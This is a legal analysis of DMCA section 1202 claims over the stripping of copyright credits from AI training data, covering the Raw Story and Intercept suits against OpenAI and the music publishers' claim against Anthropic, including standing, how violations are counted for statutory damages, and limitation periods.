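Raw Story and AlterNet had published more than 400,000 news articles and columns online, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024). In February 2024 they sued OpenAI for removing CMI from articles it used to train ChatGPT. They sued only under section 1202(b)(1), not for copyright infringement.

The two sites argued that their injury resembled infringement, because both laws let an owner decide how later versions of a work may differ from the original. Judge Colleen McMahon rejected the comparison on 7 November 2024. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Copyright Suit By 2 News Websites, For Now* quotes her as unconvinced that "the mere removal of identifying information", without dissemination, has a historical counterpart. She also barred them from seeking an injunction, because she thought ChatGPT was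 unlikely to reproduce one of their articles from so much text.

Judge McMahon suspected that the sites really wanted redress for OpenAI's use of their articles without payment, as she wrote in a passage quoted in LegalReader's *Judge Dismisses Media Copyright Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2024).

The Intercept, another news site, sued OpenAI the same month, also without an infringement claim. Two weeks after Judge McMahon's ruling, Judge Rakoff let its section 1202(b)(1) claim continue, and he gave his reasons in February 2025. OpenAI had argued that failing to credit an author isn't a harm that courts have traditionally recognized. He answered that The Intercept's claims involved "the same kind of property-based harms traditionally actionable in copyright", as Reuters' *OpenAI must face part of Intercept lawsuit over AI training* (2025) reports. The right was fairly new, but he thought it served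 the same purpose as ordinary copyright, which is to give people an incentive to create.

*Judge Rakoff's long-awaited decision allowing DMCA 1202(b)(1) claim to proceed* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) found it curious that Judge Rakoff didn't mention the earlier ruling. The two cases differed slightly, because The Intercept had a better allegation about outputs. According to *The Intercept's IP Claim Against OpenAI Holds Up, Judge Says* (Keckley, 2025), the judge considered The Intercept's only plausible allegation to be that ChatGPT regurgitated articles to users.

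Judge McMahon's insistence on dissemination makes sense for defamation, because a false statement that nobody else reads can't damage a reputation. It makes less sense for copyright, where someone who photocopies a songbook and locks the copy in a drawer may have infringed even if nobody sees it. But removing a name is different from making a copy, so comparing removal with infringement requires some link between them. Judge Rakoff relied on the similar purposes of the two copyright provisions, which is a rather loose connection.

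Judge Stein followed Judge Rakoff in 2025. Sterne Kessler's *Newsrooms vs. Neural Nets* (2025) quotes Judge Stein as finding that both kinds of claim involve injury to "an author's property right in his original work of authorship". The Intercept's case appears to be still pending. On 1 September 2026 the government filed a brief supporting OpenAI in the combined litigation. The Intercept published the brief as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026).

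### The Second Circuit revives Raw Story's case

After the dismissal, Raw Story and AlterNet proposed an amended complaint. They now argued that OpenAI's method of removing CMI itself involved copying their articles, which would ordinarily be infringement. The trial court rejected the amendment. In June 2025, Judge Stein denied a request to reconsider the dismissal (Moreno, 2025, *Judge Denies Raw Story, AlterNet's Bid To Revive OpenAI Suit*), and the sites appealed.

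At the hearing on 18 March 2026, OpenAI's lawyer couldn't say whether the company's system copied articles while removing their credits. *2nd Circ. Judge Unimpressed By OpenAI's IP Suit Stance* (Keller, 2026) reports that one judge expressed surprise.

The court ruled two to one for the news sites, according to *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026). Judge Richard Wesley wrote for the majority that the sites had standing because they had plausibly alleged unauthorized copying as part of the removal process. Raw Story (2026), reporting on its own case, quotes the court's instruction that the trial court must let the sites amend their complaint. The majority didn't decide whether OpenAI broke the law, and it left "for another day" the broader argument that losing the credits is an injury in itself.

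Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented because the sites would have suffered the same harm if the credits had stayed attached. This objection is serious because OpenAI would have made just as many copies if it had saved each article with the author's name. The majority's approach works best if a court considers the removal as it actually happened, including the copying involved. If the court instead asks what difference the missing name made, little injury remains.

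OpenAI could accept that unauthorized copying is a concrete injury and still raise the objection under section 1203(a), which requires an injury "by a violation" of section 1202. It could argue that the copying doesn't qualify because section 1202 doesn't forbid it. Raw Story could reply that the software copied the article in order to produce a version without credits, so the copying was part of the violation.

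The music publishers' allegations already fit the majority's reasoning. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music allege that Anthropic "engages in additional acts of unauthorized copying" when it curates its training text. An extraction tool that reads a lyrics page and saves the words in a new file makes another copy. The publishers could describe this more precisely, but they wouldn't need a new theory. They also sue for infringement in the same complaint, so unlike Raw Story, they don't have to defend a CMI claim on its own.

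If Judge Lee finds that the extraction copies were fair use, the comparison with infringement will be much weaker, though little of Count IV will probably be left by then.

### What California courts have said

Until late 2024, federal judges in Northern California had dismissed CMI claims against AI companies for not meeting the requirements of section 1202(b), rather than for lack of injury, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Big ruling* (2024). But standing had already come up in the dispute over GitHub's Copilot. In 2023, Judge Tigar let the programmers seek an injunction because there was a realistic risk that Copilot would reproduce their code, though he didn't at first let them seek money.

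Judge Chhabria took a simpler approach in *Kadrey v. Meta* in March 2025. He held that the authors had standing because copyright infringement is plainly a concrete injury, and they alleged that Meta had removed CMI to conceal its infringement. The music publishers make a similar allegation against Anthropic. Under this approach, a court doesn't need to decide whether the extraction tool made another copy, because the original infringement is the injury.

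Neither ruling binds Judge Lee, but Ninth Circuit decisions do. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), a case about software that records what visitors do on a website, the Ninth Circuit read *TransUnion* to require comparing the plaintiff's particular harm with a traditional one. It wasn't enough that the law the plaintiff relied on protected privacy in general. Anthropic could cite *Popa* against the argument that any breach of section 1202 injures copyright owners because the section protects them. The publishers would be safer relying on specific acts of copying.

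Press accounts of Anthropic's motions in the music cases don't mention an argument about standing. The company may have decided it would be hard to argue that a music publisher with an infringement claim has suffered no injury.

### Which harms come from the missing credits

The complaint describes several kinds of harm, most of which would be the same if Anthropic had copied the lyrics but kept every title, name and notice.

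| Alleged harm | Would it have happened with the credits intact? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic paid no license fee for training | Yes |
| Claude's new lyrics compete with the publishers' songs | Yes |
| Users receive existing lyrics without credits | Sometimes, because Claude may leave credits out anyway |
| The publishers find it harder to enforce their copyrights | Perhaps not, but they would have to show that credits help them |

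The lost license fee is the largest harm and the easiest to understand, but it comes from the copying. A fully credited copy of "Hallelujah" in the training corpus would have earned the publishers no more than an uncredited one. The publishers also allege that songs with AI-written lyrics take a share of streaming royalties, but crediting the training copies would not have prevented that either. These harms support the infringement counts and might help establish Article III standing under Judge Chhabria's approach, but they are poor evidence that removing the credits injured anyone.

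Removing the notice could cause a different kind of lost fee. Suppose a singer asks Claude for a new chorus, receives four lines of Ana Whitlock's "Harbour Road" without the notice, and records them. If Claude had printed "Lyrics © Example Songs", the singer might have asked for a license or dropped the lines. Because the notice was missing, Example Songs has lost either a fee or control of its song. The publishers come close to claiming this injury when they say that users "are not informed" that outputs contain copyrighted content, but they don't identify anyone who used a lyric in this way.

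The publishers say that removing credits denies them "valuable attribution". They have some support for calling it valuable, since their licenses typically require lyrics sites to display the credits. But much of this injury falls on the songwriters, who aren't plaintiffs. Leonard Cohen's estate has an obvious interest in his name appearing with "Hallelujah", while the publisher's clearest interest is in its own name and copyright notice. A plaintiff normally has to rely on its own injury, so the publishers' claim would be stronger if they explained how missing songwriters' names hurt their business.

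Attribution has also historically been a weak legal right in the United States. The federal copyright statute gives a general right of attribution only to the makers of certain works of visual art, such as paintings. That makes lost credit hard to match with a traditional harm, especially when the credit is missing from a corpus that nobody outside Anthropic reads.

The allegation about enforcement relates more closely to the purpose of section 1202. In paragraph 146 of the complaint, the publishers say that the removal impairs their ability to enforce their copyrights and to protect their songs from "further exploitation by the Claude models and users". A publisher would have a concrete loss if a missing notice kept it from finding an infringement for six months or forced it to pay investigators. But paragraph 146 is a single sentence, and the publishers don't mention any delay, cost or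 undetected copy in it.

Part of that sentence also concerns the future. The publishers want both an injunction and damages, and they need standing for each. Under *TransUnion*, a future harm can support an injunction if it is sufficiently likely and imminent, but a risk that never comes about generally can't support damages.

### Are the publishers better placed than Raw Story?

The publishers would have a decent case even before Judge McMahon, because they allege that Claude gave outside users word-for-word lyrics from some of their songs. Raw Story and AlterNet had no comparable examples in their original complaint. On appeal, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, they asked as a fallback for a chance to get evidence from OpenAI on whether it had disseminated their articles. The music publishers already have some evidence of that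 kind from public filings in Concord I.

Songs that reached users look more like the 1,853 reports that TransUnion sent out in *TransUnion*. The *GitHub* ruling doesn't remove this advantage, because an earlier removal of credits can cause harm when Claude generates a lyric, even if the lyric can't itself violate section 1202(b). In the same way, a faulty repair in March can cause a car crash in June.

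By summary judgment, the publishers would need evidence connecting the extraction tool to the credits missing from Claude's replies. If Claude would have left the credits out anyway, the tool didn't cause that injury.

### Does each song need its own injury?

The publishers probably need to show an injury for each song before they can collect damages for it, although one well-pleaded example might be enough to keep Count IV alive at the start. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion* that every member of a class needed standing to recover damages. That holding concerned people, not works, but the Court also said that plaintiffs must show standing for each claim they press. If removing the credits from each song is a separate violation, Anthropic can argue that the publishers must show a separate injury for each one.

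Each of the 35 companies must show its own injury, because an injury to one publisher doesn't give another the right to sue. Gene Autry's Western Music Publishing, one of the Warner companies, probably doesn't own any of the six songs that the complaint names as examples of Claude's outputs. It would need to show that Anthropic injured it through at least one song it does own. In the programmers' case, Judge Tigar similarly asked whose code Copilot had reproduced.

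How much work the publishers must do to prove standing depends on which injury Judge Lee accepts. If the injury is the copy that an extraction tool makes, they can rely on largely the same evidence they need to prove removal, so standing would add very little to their burden, even for tens of thousands of songs.

If the injury has to reach the public, the publishers would have much more to prove. Claude also reproduced more than 100 works owned by others, but those wouldn't help, and six examples are a tiny part of the publishers' list. To add more, the publishers would need Claude's output logs, which may contain nothing for an obscure song that no user ever asked about.

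## How the $25,000 would be counted

If the publishers win an award on Count IV, its size will probably depend more on the number of violations than on the amount the court sets for each. The $25,000 they demand is the maximum per violation, and Congress didn't define "violation". Courts have counted by work, by removal and by upload, but have generally refused to count each recipient. For a list of 20,000 songs, the most natural count gives $50 million to $500 million. Other counts give anywhere from $2,500 to several billion dollars.

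### The range in the statute

The official text of section 1203(c)(3)(B) on GovInfo sets the award at $2,500 to $25,000 "for each violation". Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music also ask for a separate award of up to $150,000 per work for infringement.

Section 504(c), in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 5* of the copyright statute, gives the owner one award for all the infringements of a work in the lawsuit. If Anthropic copied "Hallelujah" a thousand times, the publishers could still collect only one award for infringing it. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Copyright—Damages—Statutory Damages*, puts the usual range at $750 to $30,000 per work, rising to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The Ninth Circuit applied the one-award rule strictly in *Desire v. Manna Textiles* in 2021, when it allowed a single award against five defendants who had infringed the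 same work.

Section 1203 does not group violations by work, so the publishers can argue for several awards per song, and Anthropic can argue that a single award covers thousands of songs. The minimum award for a CMI violation is also more than three times the minimum for an infringement.

### What courts have counted

The leading case concerns one photograph, which Valencia McClatchey took on 11 September 2001, of smoke rising from the crash of United Flight 93 near her house in Pennsylvania. She alleged that an Associated Press photographer took a picture of her print and cropped out her title and copyright notice, and that the agency sent the result to its 1,147 photo subscribers. She wanted an award for each subscriber, which would have totaled between $2.9 million and $28.7 million.

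In *McClatchey v. Associated Press* (2007), the Western District of Pennsylvania limited McClatchey to two awards. The judge read "each violation" to mean "each violative act performed by Defendant", and sending the picture to all the subscribers was one act. The AP apparently accepted that the alleged removal would be another. The judge reasoned that statutory damages can give a plaintiff a windfall, and that Congress wouldn't have wanted its size to be unrelated to what the defendant did.

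In *Stockwire Research Group, Inc. v. Lebed*, a federal judge in Florida regretted that the statute doesn't define the phrase, and followed *McClatchey*. The defendants had posted a video three times without its CMI. The judge counted three violations, regardless of how many people watched, and awarded the maximum for each, $75,000 in total, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Stockwire Research Group Inc. et al. v. Lebed et al* (2008).

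Counting the defendant's acts can still produce a large number. GC2 made artwork for slot machines and accused International Game Technology and related companies of using it in online games without credit. In *GC2 Incorporated v. International Game Technology PLC et al* (2018), the Northern District of Illinois refused to count violations by the number of players, and held that several false credits in one posting made one violation. But the companies uploaded their whole catalog again whenever they launched or updated a game. At trial in 2019, the jury counted 138 uploads of one game and 94 of another, each in three sizes for phones, tablets and desktop computers, for a total of 696 violations.

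The jury found 696 violations under each of four provisions. According to the law firm Lowe Law, GC2 then asked for $69.6 million from each of three companies. That amount matches 2,784 violations at the $25,000 maximum. Judge Matthew Kennelly merged the four sets because they overlapped, chose the minimum of $2,500 per violation, and awarded $1.74 million.

Daniel Morel's case counted violations by work instead. Morel had photographed the 2010 Haiti earthquake, and Agence France-Presse and Getty Images distributed eight of his pictures under other names. The jury found one violation of section 1202(a) and one of section 1202(b) for each picture, sixteen in all. Judge Alison Nathan of the Southern District of New York held in *Agence France Presse v. Morel* (2014) that the statute defines a violation "on a work-by-work basis", and that Morel didn't have to prove a separate injury for each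 picture. Her ruling helps the music publishers with section 1203(a), but it helps less with Article III standing because the Supreme Court decided *TransUnion* seven years later.

Juries can also count removals directly. The investment firm Kayne Anderson bought one subscription to the newsletter *Oil Daily*, and a partner shared it with colleagues and outsiders, according to Stanford's *Energy Intelligence Group, Inc. v. Kayne Anderson Capital Advisors, LP* (2020). The jury in *Energy Intelligence Grp., Inc. v. Kayne Anderson Capital Advisors, LP* found that the firm had removed or altered CMI 425 times and set damages at $2,500 each time, or about $1.06 million in total.

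None of these rulings binds Judge Lee, and the Ninth Circuit doesn't appear to have decided how to count CMI violations. The nearest authority is *Propet v. Shugart*, a 2007 decision by a federal trial court in Washington State, which Judge Nathan cited in support of counting by work. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2023), the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar attempt to lump works together and allowed an infringement award for each of 2,700 photographs, although they were all in one database. That ruling interprets section 504(c), so it supports the publishers only by analogy.

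### Is one run of the software one violation?

Anthropic's best argument for a small number of violations comes from *McClatchey*. If its engineers ran Newspaper once over a collection of web pages, they arguably performed one act, and the award for all the songs in the collection would be at most $25,000.

The argument takes "violative act" further than McClatchey does. That case involved only one photograph, so the judge never had to decide what happens when one act strips the credits from many works. In the slot-machine case, one upload could contain both games, and the jury counted it for each. Even the defendants' lowest count treated the two games separately. It would also be strange for a company to owe 20,000 awards if it deleted the credits from 20,000 lyrics by hand, but only one if it wrote a program to do it.

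The publishers would have trouble winning much more than one award per song for the same cleaned page. Under Judge Kennelly's 2018 ruling, removing a page's title, songwriter and copyright notice together should count as one violation. To add a second violation under section 1202(b)(3), the publishers would have to prove distribution, and the court might still count the two as one.

If the publishers prove distribution through Claude's replies, the violations become harder to count. Anthropic could compare a user's request to a download, which Judge Kennelly refused to count. The publishers could answer that Anthropic's computers generate each reply afresh, which is closer to a new upload.

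### An illustration with 20,000 songs

The publishers say only that their list contains "tens of thousands" of songs. The figures below use 20,000 as an illustration and would apply if the publishers proved a violation for every song.

| What the court counts | Violations | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One run of the extraction tool | 1 | $2,500 to $25,000 |
| Each song once | 20,000 | $50 million to $500 million |
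| Each song under both paragraphs | 40,000 | $100 million to $1 billion |
| Each song on ten separate web pages | 200,000 | $500 million to $5 billion |
| Each song for each of 16 Claude models | 320,000 | $800 million to $8 billion |

To get even $50 million, the publishers would have to prove every element of the claim for each song and show that the removal was recent enough to sue over. If they did this for only 5,000 songs, the range would fall to $12.5 million to $125 million. Many songs also have several publishers, and the statute doesn't specify whether each can collect for the same removal.

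The ten-page figure assumes that Anthropic removed credits from ten pages for every song and that Judge Lee treats each removal as a violation. Ten such pages are possible for a hit but unlikely for an obscure album track.

The last row multiplies by 16 because the publishers allege that Anthropic assembles a new corpus for each Claude model, and they name 16 public releases. To justify that count, they would have to prove that all 20,000 songs were in every corpus and that Anthropic removed the credits again each time, since copying a file that already lacks credits doesn't remove any. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus came out in the same month and may well have shared their training text.

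The repeated uploads in GC2's case don't fill this gap, because Judge Kennelly counted them as distributions to a server that players could access, and a new corpus normally stays inside Anthropic.

For comparison, infringement awards for the same 20,000 songs would run from $15 million to $600 million, or up to $3 billion if Anthropic infringed willfully. Anthropic settled *Bartz* for $1.5 billion. A CMI award of $8 billion would be more than twice the maximum infringement award for the same songs, a good reason to doubt that a court would accept the calculation in the last row.

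### What could bring the figure down

Courts and juries have wide discretion between $2,500 and $25,000. In Morel's case, the jury could consider the difficulty of proving his losses, how and why the violations happened, and the need for deterrence. The *Oil Daily* jury and Judge Kennelly both chose the minimum despite large numbers of violations, which suggests that the lower end of each range above is the better guide. However, the court in *Stockwire* awarded the maximum.

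Going below the minimum is harder. The jury in Morel awarded $20,000 for sixteen violations, half the statutory minimum. Judge Nathan let the award stand because Morel hadn't challenged it after the trial. The music publishers' lawyers would probably challenge a similar mistake.

Section 1203(c)(5) lets a court reduce or cancel the whole award if the defendant proves it "was not aware and had no reason to believe" that it was violating the law. Anthropic could point to the uncertainty over whether an extraction tool "removes" CMI. But the publishers can win only by proving that Anthropic at least had reasonable grounds to know it was helping or hiding infringement, and if they prove that, Anthropic will struggle to show that it violated the law innocently. This defense would be weaker still for removals after the October 2023 complaint in Concord I.

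The publishers can choose their actual losses and Anthropic's profits instead, at any time before final judgment. They probably won't, because those losses must result from the CMI violation, and most of the harm they describe comes from the copying. They would have a similar problem working out how much of Anthropic's profit came from leaving credits out of the training text.

Anthropic could also argue that the publishers would be collecting twice for the same injury. Some courts have refused to combine the two awards. Judge Nathan let Morel collect both because copyright and CMI law protect different interests, and she presumed that the jury had followed its instruction not to compensate him twice. Morel received $1.2 million for infringement on top of the $20,000. GC2 kept about $16.3 million for infringement as well as its CMI award. But a jury that had already given the publishers hundreds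 of millions of dollars for copying might see little reason to award more than the CMI minimum.

A copyright owner's failure to limit its own losses is a weaker defense. Kayne Anderson argued that it owed nothing for losses the newsletter's publisher could have prevented, but the Fifth Circuit held in *Energy Intelligence Grp, Inc. v. Kayne Anderson* (2020) that failure to limit losses is not a complete defense to statutory damages for CMI violations. Under that ruling, Anthropic couldn't defeat Count IV simply by showing that the publishers waited too long to complain.

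An award wildly out of proportion to the offense can violate constitutional due process, but courts rarely find a violation. *Tenenbaum* (2011) concerned a student who had shared 30 songs online. The jury awarded $675,000, and the First Circuit upheld the award in 2013. In April 2025 the Eleventh Circuit upheld statutory damages above the plaintiffs' actual losses in a trademark case, according to IP Update's *Statutory Damages*.

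Those awards were much smaller than the figures in the table. The Ninth Circuit has been more receptive to due process challenges when a fixed minimum adds up to an enormous total. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a company made about 1.85 million unlawful robocalls, and the minimum of $500 per call came to $925 million. The court held that such a total can violate due process even if the amount per call is lawful, and told the trial judge to reconsider it. Anthropic would surely cite the case against any count with a minimum of $800 million.

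A court may triple the damages if a defendant commits another violation within three years after a final judgment against it for an earlier one. No court has entered a CMI judgment against Anthropic in the music cases, so damages could be tripled only for later conduct.

### The three-year limit and the choices of 2021

Section 507(b) gives a plaintiff three years to sue after a copyright claim accrues. The publishers sued on 28 August 2026, five years after Anthropic's staff allegedly chose Newspaper over jusText. But choosing software doesn't violate section 1202, so the relevant dates are when Anthropic removed CMI and when the publishers could have found out about the removal.

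Under Ninth Circuit precedent, a copyright claim accrues when the owner discovers the violation or reasonably should have. If Judge Lee applies that rule to CMI, Anthropic must argue that the publishers should have known before 28 August 2023. It could cite The Pile's 2020 paper, which named the extraction tools, and its own 2021 paper, which disclosed that Anthropic trained on The Pile and Common Crawl. Neither paper disclosed which software Anthropic itself used on lyrics pages. The messages about jusText became public only after the first music publishers sued in Concord I.

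That complaint gave the publishers much clearer notice in October 2023, and they sued less than two months before the complaint's third anniversary. A jury may have to decide what they should have known before then. In the *Oil Daily* case, the jury answered the same kind of question about a July 2011 cut-off date and found for the newsletter's publisher.

In *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024), which Warner Chappell lost, the Supreme Court held that a copyright owner with a timely infringement claim can recover damages however old the infringement is. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the time limit runs from when the owner discovers the infringement. Since the same time limit covers CMI claims, the publishers could use the ruling to seek awards for removals in 2021.

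If the limitations period instead ran from each removal, the publishers could not recover for removals before 28 August 2023. Fourteen of the 16 models came out after that date, so the per-model range would still be $700 million to $7 billion if Anthropic removed the credits again for each one. If it removed them once in 2021 and kept reusing the stripped pages, the removal claim for those pages would be too late.

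### Do the songs have to be registered?

The owner of an American work must normally register the copyright before suing for infringement. To receive statutory damages for infringement, the owner must generally have registered before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Samuelson and Wheatland discuss this condition in their law review article on statutory damages. The provisions imposing these conditions refer to infringement, not to section 1202, so the publishers should be able to claim CMI damages even for a song they never registered.

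This makes little difference to the present list, because the publishers say they have registered every song on it. But they don't give the registration dates. If they registered a song too late to claim statutory damages for infringement, they could still seek $2,500 to $25,000 for its missing credits. The same would apply to unregistered songs if Judge Lee allowed them to expand the list, which they say they intend to request.
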